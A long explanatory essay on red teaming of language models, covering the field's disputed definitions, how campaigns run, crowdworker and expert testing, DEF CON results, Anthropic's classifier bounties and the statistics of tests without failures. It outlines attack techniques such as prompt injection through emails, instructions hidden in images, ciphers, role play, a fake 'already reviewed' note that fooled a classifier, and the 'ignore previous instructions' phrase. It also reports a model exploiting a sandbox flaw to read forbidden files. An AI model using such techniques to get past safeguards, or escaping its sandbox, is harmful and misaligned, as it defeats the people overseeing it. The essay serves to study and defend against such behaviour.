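OpenAI described several layers of defence for GPT-5.6. It trains the model to refuse, monitors the model's internal activity with classifiers that can interrupt an answer, scans some conversations to block unsafe output, and looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. It reports that the safeguards on the largest model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than before. They also obstruct some legitimate users, who can resend their prompts to a less capable model. OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. Ghost's developers could resolve their case within a day, but OpenAI expects to keep running automated attacks for as long as the model is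 in use.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why Ghost's type of repair has no equivalent for language models. Programmers can make a database keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no such boundary to enforce. He doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises developers to limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds. Jailbreaks, which he doesn't discuss, are arguably harder to prevent in one respect. The user is entitled to give the model instructions, so even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not stop a jailbreak.

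### The case for treating it as a branch of security

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, nevertheless argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Their main reason is that companies deploy models inside a lot of ordinary software, and attackers use whichever part is weakest. A team that tests only the model may miss an unprotected database next to it, and a conventional security team may ignore the model. Combining components can also create risks that none of them has on its own.

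They support this with an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers described one, but none reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand or scanning for weaknesses. This is stronger evidence about publications than about practice, since researchers who write up a new attack may leave out these steps.

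Sinha and colleagues want AI teams to adopt two security habits in particular. The first is using a specific threat model based on what real attackers do. A team with such a model would ask whether a jailbreak gives a criminal anything that a web search would not. According to critics whom Sinha and colleagues cite, jailbreak researchers often ignore this question. The second is agreeing on rules of engagement that bind both sides. The system's owner would set the scope and protect good-faith testers from legal action, and the testers would stay within that scope and report what they found under an agreed procedure. The two sides would also decide who warns other companies. Sinha and colleagues cite a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting training data. OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too.

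Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties, because security's structure might not suit a field that is changing so fast. Sinha and colleagues answer that an attacker doesn't care whether a weakness counts as an AI problem or a software problem. Their argument is convincing for attacks, especially on agents, which can reach files and email. It is much weaker for harms such as a wrong dose or a biased ranking, where there is no attacker to imitate. For those harms, Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in psychologists, sociologists and other specialists. Security can then contribute an agreed scope and a reporting procedure, but the specialists have to supply most of the judgement.

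OpenAI's practice is somewhere between the two views. The company runs separate bounties for safety and security, with different rules, but staff from both teams assess the safety reports and can move a report from one programme to the other.

### The case for questioning whole systems

Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have made red teaming too narrow by reducing it to looking for flaws in finished models. They describe the practice as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a group challenges the assumptions behind a plan. Their history of red teaming gives more weight to planning than to break-ins. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the US military set up red team units and a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to question plans and consider alternatives.

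They propose red teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and at the last, what happens to the stored data. Teams would still test the model itself, and each kind of work would inform the other. Suppose a benefits office plans a chatbot for claimants. Attacking the model will show whether a user can make it insult people, but a team that questions the plan may ask what happens to a claimant who misses a deadline because the chatbot gave the wrong date, and whether a printed calendar would work better.

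The objection is that a practice this broad is hard to distinguish from good management. A company that calls every meeting where people raise criticisms red teaming can claim to have done a lot of it without anyone attacking the product. Narrow tests at least produce transcripts that others can check. Majumdar and colleagues also don't test their framework, so nobody knows whether it would prevent more failures than spending the same money on attacks. They do make a good point about timing, because a team that first sees the product when it is finished is too late to question the decision to build it.

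They are also less confident than Sinha and colleagues about borrowing from security. They recommend many security methods but concede that these may not transfer, because models are unpredictable and much depends on the people around the models.

### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues apply the phrase to treating red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI, not to red teaming itself. Besides the 104 papers, they reviewed six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON.

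The six exercises had little in common. Some organisations ran one round of tests and others several, and some early work that testers called red teaming was open-ended exploration of what a model could do. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Testers more often had a broad goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, than a specific threat model. Only three exercises led to published examples of what the testers had found, and only one of those to a full set of 38,961 attacks. No exercise came with a complete account of its costs. All six found problems, but outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed them, and no company withheld a model as a result.

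That last finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a company that repairs what its testers find may have no reason to cancel a release, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see everything companies did in private. They also report that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so the tests were not just for show. Their criticism still applies when the tests are useful, because internal teams have an interest in seeing the product released, outside teams usually lack the power to stop it, and the public is asked to trust a process whose results it cannot inspect.

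As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which version of the model the team will test, what resources it has, and who must fix the problems it finds. When NIST asked for comments on red teaming, even firms experienced in it asked for clearer standards, and Google complained that people used the term as a catch-all. Some developers have since disclosed more. OpenAI, for example, states that it used over 700,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. But the unfinished retest of GPT-5.5 is the kind of gap that Feffer and colleagues complained about two years earlier.

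All three groups want explicit threat models and a proper procedure for reporting and following up flaws. Sinha and colleagues and Majumdar and colleagues also want teams to test whole systems, whereas Feffer and colleagues deal mainly with tests of models. The agreement counts for less than it seems to, because Sinha, Feffer and Hoda Heidari worked on both of the Carnegie Mellon papers. The main disagreement is over whether red teaming has to imitate an adversary. Sinha and colleagues consider this its defining feature, while Majumdar and colleagues object to treating red teaming as a strictly adversarial exercise. On Sinha and colleagues' view, a team that asks whether the benefits office needs a chatbot is not red teaming, even if its question prevents more harm than any jailbreak report.

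## How people red-team a language model

The same Microsoft team plays criminals in some exercises and ordinary users in others, and follows much the same steps in both. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls such an exercise a campaign, meaning an effort with a defined scope to test a particular model, product or area of concern.

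### From the threat model to the retest

A campaign starts with a decision about which harms to test for. For each area of testing, Ahmad and colleagues ask what the risk is, who it would harm, and who or what would cause it. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first list of harms, because they have seen early test results and know what the new model should be able to do. Outside testers then add to the list or make it more specific.

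In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft recommend starting with the damage someone could do in the real world and working backwards to the attacks that would cause it. This rules out some tests. A small model may not understand base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, so hiding requests in base64 to get them past such a model is probably a waste of time. The use also matters, because the same model can do much more harm summarising patient records than helping a novelist.

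Organisers recruit testers largely according to the harms they want to investigate. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the risk that a model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it was more interested in experience with misinformation and biased pictures. The organisers also decide which version of the model the testers will attack, which has large effects described below.

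Testers then get instructions that explain what the model can do, what safeguards it has, which harms to look for and how to write up the results. OpenAI keeps these instructions open-ended when it hopes to discover new risks, and specifies the subject and the attacker when it wants to examine a known one. The interface also influences what testers try. They tend to behave like customers when they use the ordinary product, while API access lets them send prompts by script. OpenAI has also used a platform that shows several answers side by side so that testers can compare them quickly.

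The tester sends the model a prompt, reads the answer and decides what to try next. For each finding, the tester usually records the prompt and answer or the whole conversation, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it.

After the sessions, the developer's staff work out whether each example breaks one of their rules. Sometimes no rule applies, and they have to write one or decide how they want the model to behave. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered, unprompted, in an imitation of the user's voice. The words might be harmless, but a criminal could use the same ability for fraud. OpenAI wanted the model to keep to its preset voices, so it added safeguards and built a test that detects when it uses any other voice.

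Developers can fix problems before release if the campaign starts early enough. Testers of DALL-E 2 got around its ban on sexual images by using "visual synonyms", and OpenAI strengthened the defences before it launched the product. The last stage is to test the repaired model again. Microsoft alternated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 language models, a process Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. They add that a repair may introduce new risks, so it may be better for attackers and defenders to work together continuously than in a single round.

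### Crowdworkers

The 38,961 attacks that Feffer and colleagues found published in full came from a campaign Anthropic ran in 2022, before it had released a chatbot. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 people in the United States for this campaign. They found 307 of them mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the rest through the freelancing site Upwork.

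The workers' instructions were to hold an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". They saw some example topics but chose their own, and wrote a short description of their plan before starting. They had to stay on one topic per conversation and avoid obvious swearing. After every message, they saw two answers from the model and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations ended within four exchanges. The worker then rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour.

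Showing two answers doubled the chances of catching a bad one and produced thousands of pairs in which a person had marked one answer as worse. Ganguli and colleagues used these pairs to train a preference model, a separate model that scores answers for harmlessness.

Ganguli and colleagues tested models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (weights), and four types. The plain model had one example conversation showing it how to act as an assistant. The prompted model had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. For the rejection-sampling model, the prompted model wrote 16 answers and a preference model selected the two least harmful. The fourth type was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they had.

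Only the models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by the lowest harmlessness score in each conversation. The other three types showed no trend with size. The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one, although the same kind of prompt had looked effective in earlier tests with fixed questions. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that those questions were less adversarial than a person in conversation. Rejection sampling gave the most protection, but largely because those models evaded questions, which makes them less useful. At 52 billion parameters, the model trained with human feedback scored as well as the one using rejection sampling.

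People often cite the result about size without its main qualification, which is that the workers' own ratings of success showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The trend appears only in the harmlessness score, which training with human feedback had taught the models to maximise. Larger models may have become better at getting high scores without becoming much harder for people to attack. The workers' ratings are also imperfect, since other people who read the same conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. The trend survived a statistical adjustment for differences between workers, so it probably does not come from stronger attackers happening to get the smaller models. The evidence is only suggestive and comes from models that are now very old, so it does not establish a general law.

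Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks across all the models. Paying by the task lowered quality, because some workers wrote a template for requesting insults and reused it for one group after another. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The workers' pay was at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

Ganguli and colleagues warned the workers about the content, encouraged them to avoid topics they found upsetting, and let the people who later reviewed the transcripts preview and skip them. Those reviewers reported very little distress, averaging 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4 for "upset". But there were only 15 of them, all people who had kept doing the work.

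The campaign also shows where general workers fall short. Some asked the models how to make bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether these workers had the expertise to judge the answers. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the training data included programs. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the workers' data.

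### Subject experts

Anthropic turned to experts, who can tell whether an answer would work, to test for what it calls frontier threats, meaning dangers to national security such as biological weapons. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how the company started with people who had decades of experience in a field. Together they worked out which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to be dangerous. Accuracy and frequency matter because a person who wants to cause harm often needs many correct pieces of information in the right order, so one alarming paragraph may not help them.

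Anthropic thinks that subject experts and language model experts need to spend a combined total of at least 100 hours working with a model for each field they test. Some of that time goes to training the testers, since a biologist may not know how to prompt or jailbreak a model. In its trial project, the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts over six months, which is about four weeks of full-time work for one person.

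The experts found that the model could sometimes give accurate and detailed information at an expert level, though it did so infrequently in most of the areas they studied. Larger models were more capable, and Anthropic worried in July 2023 that the risk could become real within two or three years if developers did nothing. Anthropic also found that changes in training reduced harmful answers and that classifiers made it harder to collect all the pieces of information. It used both measures in its public model.

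Anthropic kept the details secret because they might help someone build a weapon. This is a good reason, but outsiders have to take the company's word for how serious the answers were. The project also mixed red teaming with the measurement of dangerous capabilities. The experts jailbroke the model, but they used a secure version without the public product's monitoring, and they spent much of their time testing what information it could provide.

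Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) names the outside organisations that test the company's models against its usage policy, including Thorn on child safety and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections. Most of Anthropic's red teaming was in English and from an American point of view. To correct for this, it joined a project in Singapore that tested models in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay on topics relevant to people there.

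OpenAI has used outside testers since DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons: outsiders discover new risks, test the safeguards, bring knowledge the company lacks, and are independent. There are good examples of the first three. Scientists, for instance, tested how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments and advise on laboratory safety.

The claim of independence is weaker. In such a campaign, OpenAI selects the testers, sets the scope and decides what to publish. Ahmad and colleagues note that testers may have their own research or business interests and benefit from seeing a model early. They treat this as unfair to competitors, but it may also make testers reluctant to annoy the company that invites them. Outside experts have fewer conflicts of interest than employees, but they still have some. Ahmad and colleagues also want red teaming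 to come with thresholds set by someone outside the company, which would leave the developer less room to explain away a bad result.

### An in-house team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to find conventional security flaws and ways of fooling older kinds of machine learning. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. In a growing share of these, it looked for harmful content as well as security flaws.

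Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding by its system, actor, technique, weakness and impact. In one of their examples, an assistant summarises a user's emails, and a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant display a malicious link. The system is the assistant, and the actor is the scammer. The technique is prompt injection, the weakness is that the model usually fails to separate instructions from other text, and the impact is whatever happens when the user clicks the link. The actor may also be someone with no bad intentions. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for an ordinary user to come across harmful content by accident than for an attacker to extract it on purpose.

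Their case studies show how varied the work is:

- One team found that a model which refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the same instructions appeared as text in an image.
- Another connected a jailbroken model to speech software and built a working prototype of an automated telephone scammer.
- Testers played people in distress, such as someone who had just lost a relative, to see how a chatbot would respond. Psychologists, sociologists and doctors are helping Microsoft write guidelines for such tests.
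- To look for gender bias, testers asked an image generator for a secretary and a boss without mentioning their sex. They requested 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand.
- An AI system for processing video turned out to rely on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A malicious video file could make the system give away details of its internal resources. The developers updated the program and cut it off from the network.

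The gender test involves no attack and is closer to measurement. The video flaw is outside the model, so a team that only typed prompts at a chatbot would have missed it. This supports Sinha and colleagues' argument that attackers target the weakest part of a product. In another operation, Microsoft's testers used prompts in a less widely spoken language to discover the names of internal functions, then obtained private data by using prompt injection to make the system write a script that ran those functions.

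The testers wrote those prompts by hand. Researchers have devised methods that use a model's weights to calculate the input most likely to make it fail, but Bullwinkel and colleagues find that simple techniques often work as well or better. Most commercial products don't give outsiders access to the weights, and real attackers have little reason to use a complex method when a simple one works.

An in-house team can test products before release and again as they change. Microsoft's team only finds the problems, and the staff who build each product are responsible for repairing them. This division makes sense because the builders know the product best, but it makes the team's value depend on people it doesn't manage. Of the five case studies, only the one about video describes a repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report what share of products failed or what share of flaws were fixed, so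 their lessons are more useful as advice than as evidence that the method works. As the number of products grew, purely manual testing became impractical, and the team now relies heavily on its own automation software, PyRIT.

### The public at DEF CON

A public event brings in a large number of people, but they have less expertise and shorter sessions. At DEF CON in August 2023, each contestant had 50 minutes (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*). Contestants could try 21 tasks on models from eight organisations: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*).

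*Generative Red Team Challenge* reports that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Contestants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had completed a task. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions. The organisers give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but their totals work out at 42%.

The rates varied greatly from task to task, as ITPro Today reported from the organisers' later analysis:

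| What contestants had to get the model to do | Accepted submissions |
|---|---|
| Make a mathematical mistake | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 61% |
| Give false information about the law | 45% |
| Treat similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently | 40% |
| Say that some groups of people are worth less than others | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

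These are shares of submissions, and contestants submitted only when they believed they had succeeded. Across all conversations, the overall success rate was about 15%. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary users, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table suggests that the developers had protected their models much better against offensive statements than against false ones. All the rates are for models from 2023, and the one for mathematics is not a reliable guide to later models.

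The well-known trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a false assumption worked much better. One contestant asked what it meant for the world economy that Qatar was the biggest producer of iron, and the chatbot accepted the false premise and wrote about the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. An innocent user with a mistaken belief might ask the same thing. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

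OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the official summary, which similarly reports that the best strategies, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority, were hard to tell apart from normal use. The summary also lists role play among the successes, whereas ITPro Today reports that the chatbots mostly resisted it. The accounts may be compatible, since ITPro Today refers to familiar versions, such as the evil twin, that developers had probably already trained against.

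The event could not show which company's model was safest, because the data did not identify the companies and their entries were not comparable. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. The organisers reasonably reply that customers face the same mixture.

The organisers changed the format in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes that year's event as less flashy, more procedural, and an attempt to simulate a realistic evaluation. Contestants had to demonstrate major flaws in a model instead of collecting single bad answers, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. This is closer to the generalising step of the flaw hypothesis method. Other organisers have kept the emphasis on volume. NIST reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts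 to hijack AI agents in a contest run by the company Gray Swan.

### What testers are allowed to see

A team's results depend on its access to the model as well as its skill. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four versions of a model that a developer might give testers, each with drawbacks.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model is beginning to be able to do | How the finished product behaves; the model may also be awkward to use |
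| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses, and what later training has added | The full protection that customers will have |
| Before release, with safeguards on the model and the system | Whether the filters around the model work | Monitoring and enforcement against users who break the rules |
| After release | How the whole product behaves, including enforcement | The chance to fix problems before the public finds them |

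Testers also vary in how much they know about the defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most detailed account of generous access. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop jailbreaks, before and after the company deployed them.

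Anthropic gave these testers prototypes of its safeguards and models at every level of protection, from none to full. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past one defence after another. Because the unprotected model refused nothing, they could also see what a successful attack would obtain and judge how harmful it was. To guide their search, the company shared documents about the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the exact requests it prohibited.

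The testers could also see the classifiers' scores. Suppose a classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. An ordinary attacker whose message is blocked learns only that it was blocked. A tester who rewords the message and sees the score drop from 0.95 to 0.70 knows that the change helped, even though the classifier still blocks the message, and can build on it.

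The testers found several kinds of flaw. They could get past an early classifier by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched this. They also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards because it wanted to remove the whole class of weakness rather than just this example. Weissman's generalising step is meant to produce repairs of this kind.

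These testers have the classifier's scores and a list of its known weaknesses, which a criminal doesn't, so a successful attack by them may overstate the immediate danger. Their failures are more informative than other people's, however, because Anderson's complaint about tiger teams applies less to a team with this much access. Developers can get some of the same benefit by paying outsiders who have less access. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, for example, offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards.

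Anthropic also credits the length of the collaboration. The two institutes got to know the system over many months and were in daily contact with the company at critical times. This account comes from the company whose product was under attack, and it doesn't include the number of testers or a measure of how much harder the system became to break. But its descriptions of what went wrong are specific enough to be convincing.

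### Turning findings into repeatable tests

A human red-teaming campaign is expensive, and a developer can't run a new one every time it changes a model. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to turn what people find into automated tests.

At Anthropic, experts begin by writing a threat model and probing the model being tested in whatever way seems promising. As they learn which approaches work, they settle on a more standard set of prompts. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on these, and the company can rerun the whole set in a fraction of the time. Anthropic has used this process for national security risks and for questions about elections.

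In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites each user's request before it reaches the image generator. Human testers found gaps in the system's safeguards involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like theirs. It then used another GPT-4 model as a classifier to check whether the rewriting model had refused each bad request or made it acceptable. Because GPT-4 both wrote the extra prompts and graded the responses, the test may have missed problems that GPT-4 doesn't recognize.

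A finding can also suggest a test that uses none of the original prompts. When testers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether one model could encrypt or compress a message for another model to read.

OpenAI still reuses human findings in this way. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handles difficult requests from real use and from human red teaming more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work.

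Such comparisons have the limits of any benchmark. The variations add wordings of an attack that someone has already thought of, and a language model asked for a thousand versions of one trick will mostly return the same trick. Developers may also train new models to resist the attacks in their own collections. A rising score then shows that they have learned from past campaigns, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model will do against a person with a new idea. Ahmad and colleagues note that models change so often that the findings of one campaign may no longer apply to the current version.

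### What developers report in 2026

Developers now routinely mention human red teaming in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI attributes its confidence in GPT-6 Astra partly to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", along with new rounds of automated attacks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported internal and external red teaming of the safeguards that keep its model Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Those safeguards detect such requests and pass them to an older, less capable model. Anthropic's reporting on prompt injection also has sections on external red teaming and a live bug bounty.

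Readers can judge a claim that outsiders tested a model only if they know how many testers there were, how long they had and what they could see. "External testing" can mean 150 hours with biosecurity experts or 50 minutes at a convention. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that developers use different techniques to test for the same threat, and carry out the same technique differently, which makes it hard to compare the safety of their models.

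Some reports give individual findings. For example, an outside partner saw Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, and read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic published the incident and itself rated the severity as low.

Passing a government test is also only as reassuring as the test is strong. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the model went through the standard testing process with the US government, which asked for no changes. The commentator suspects that the testers don't understand what they are dealing with.

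The public keeps testing a model after release, whether or not the developer organises the testing. Shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak.

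## How much people can test in the time available

Throughput is the number of attack attempts that testers make and assess in a given time. Coverage is the share of the possible kinds of failure that they have tested for. A campaign can have high throughput but low coverage. For example, when Anthropic's crowdworkers reused one template for insults, every message counted toward throughput, but the company learned very little from each one after the first few.

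Coverage is hard to estimate because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can fail, and even a partial list soon becomes unmanageable. A developer who wants to check 20 kinds of harm, using 15 attack strategies in 10 languages, has 3,000 combinations to test. Trying each one 20 times, to allow for randomness in the replies, takes 60,000 attempts. Repeating everything with the request hidden in an image doubles that to 120,000, which still covers only attack strategies that somebody already knows.

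### Two tests of one defence

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden. A language model generates examples of both, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier screens the user's input, and another checks the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway.

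*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, an invitation-only bounty that Anthropic ran with HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes. Anthropic and HackerOne received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Of those invited, 183 were active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. Participants had about two months to get a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak that worked on all ten would earn $15,000, and partial successes earned less. A language model graded the answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from a model with no safeguards. Participants knew how the defence was designed, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

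Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports got passing answers to all ten questions, although nine got more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the best single report got answers to five questions, and the best participant got answers to six across all of their reports. Many of the strongest reports exploited the grading, for instance by eliciting very long answers that gained points through length. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a setup mistake let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

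People usually describe this test as 3,000 hours of red teaming, which is roughly the low end of the estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated a mean of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) from usage logs calibrated against participants' self-reported hours. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate. The mean is about 26 hours per active participant, or three hours a week.

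The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is a large qualification to the result. No company could have sold it, and a defence that blocks so many requests is presumably easier to make secure.

In the second test, open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, participants tried to get a demonstration system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Automated grading showed them at once whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own announcement and account of the results, reports that nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days and that four teams did so on the sixth and seventh.

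One of the four used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another's jailbreak borderline universal, because they had to feed the model parts of one answer and substantially rework the prompt for some other questions. The remaining two teams used several different jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had promised $10,000 for the first complete pass and $20,000 for the first with a universal jailbreak. It also rewarded the other two teams, which brought the total to $55,000. The most successful attacks were ciphers, role play, swapping harmful words for innocent ones, and prompt injection.

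Anthropic's headline number of 339 participants counts only people who passed at least one question. The rates in the table are calculated from the figures for everyone, which are in a footnote.

| | Passed at least one question | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 339 | 13,960 |
| Interactions | over 300,000 | over 800,000 |
| Estimated hours | about 3,700 | over 10,000 |
| Interactions per person | about 885 | about 57 |
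| Hours per person | about 11 | about 0.7 |
| Interactions per hour | about 81 | about 80 |

More than 97% of the people who tried the system never passed a question, in about 500,000 interactions between them. Opening a test to the public greatly increases the amount of testing, but much of the increase comes from people who are unlikely to get past the defence.

Eighty-one interactions an hour is one every 44 seconds, including the time the model takes to answer. That leaves little time to read a technical reply and think of something new, so many of the interactions were probably small changes to the previous message. The 300,000 attempts must have contained far fewer distinct ideas, but nobody has published a count of them.

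The two tests differed in too many ways to show that the public did better than the invited testers. The questions were different, the public got instant feedback, and Anthropic had by then reworked its classifiers to refuse fewer harmless requests. The company has kept using human testers since. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) present the next version of the defence in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They thank HackerOne for supporting another round of human red teaming, and the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking versions of the system.

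### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a test of that length would turn up at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

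If 300,000 random trials, the number of interactions in the table's first column, produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/300,000, or one in 100,000. A hypothetical service that answers a billion messages a day with a failure rate just below that bound would produce nearly 10,000 failures a day. It might also produce none, and the test can't distinguish between these cases. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure. At 81 trials an hour, that would take about 37 million hours, or roughly 18,500 people working full time for a year.

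The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the system will face. Attacks that people choose are far from a random sample, and this has opposite effects for accidents and for attacks.

The result is more reassuring about accidents because the testers were trying to cause harm. Most users ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets, and their messages are much less likely to produce instructions for a weapon than messages written for that purpose. If 300,000 deliberate attempts had all failed, the rate in ordinary use would almost certainly be far below one in 100,000. This holds only for the kinds of harm the testers were trying to cause. Spending a week asking about chemical weapons doesn't show testers how often the model gives the wrong dose for a medicine.

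The result is less reassuring for attacks, because a thousand rewordings of one idea are not independent trials. If the idea is bad, nearly all of them will fail. If the 300,000 attempts had contained 1,000 distinct ideas, *n* would be closer to 1,000, and the bound would be 0.3% of ideas. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the testers' ideas are a random sample of the ones future attackers will have.

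Attackers also learn, so their chance of success changes over time. All four complete passes in Anthropic's seven-day challenge came in the last two days. If each had been equally likely to come on any day, the chance of this would be (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Learning is the most likely explanation, although Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, which may have drawn in better attackers or made people try harder. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it or publish it, and the system's failure rate against anyone who has it jumps from nearly zero to nearly one.

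### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information out of a small test. A tester who sends a query once learns only whether that one answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer. Jailbreaks that appear to have failed often have a small chance of working.

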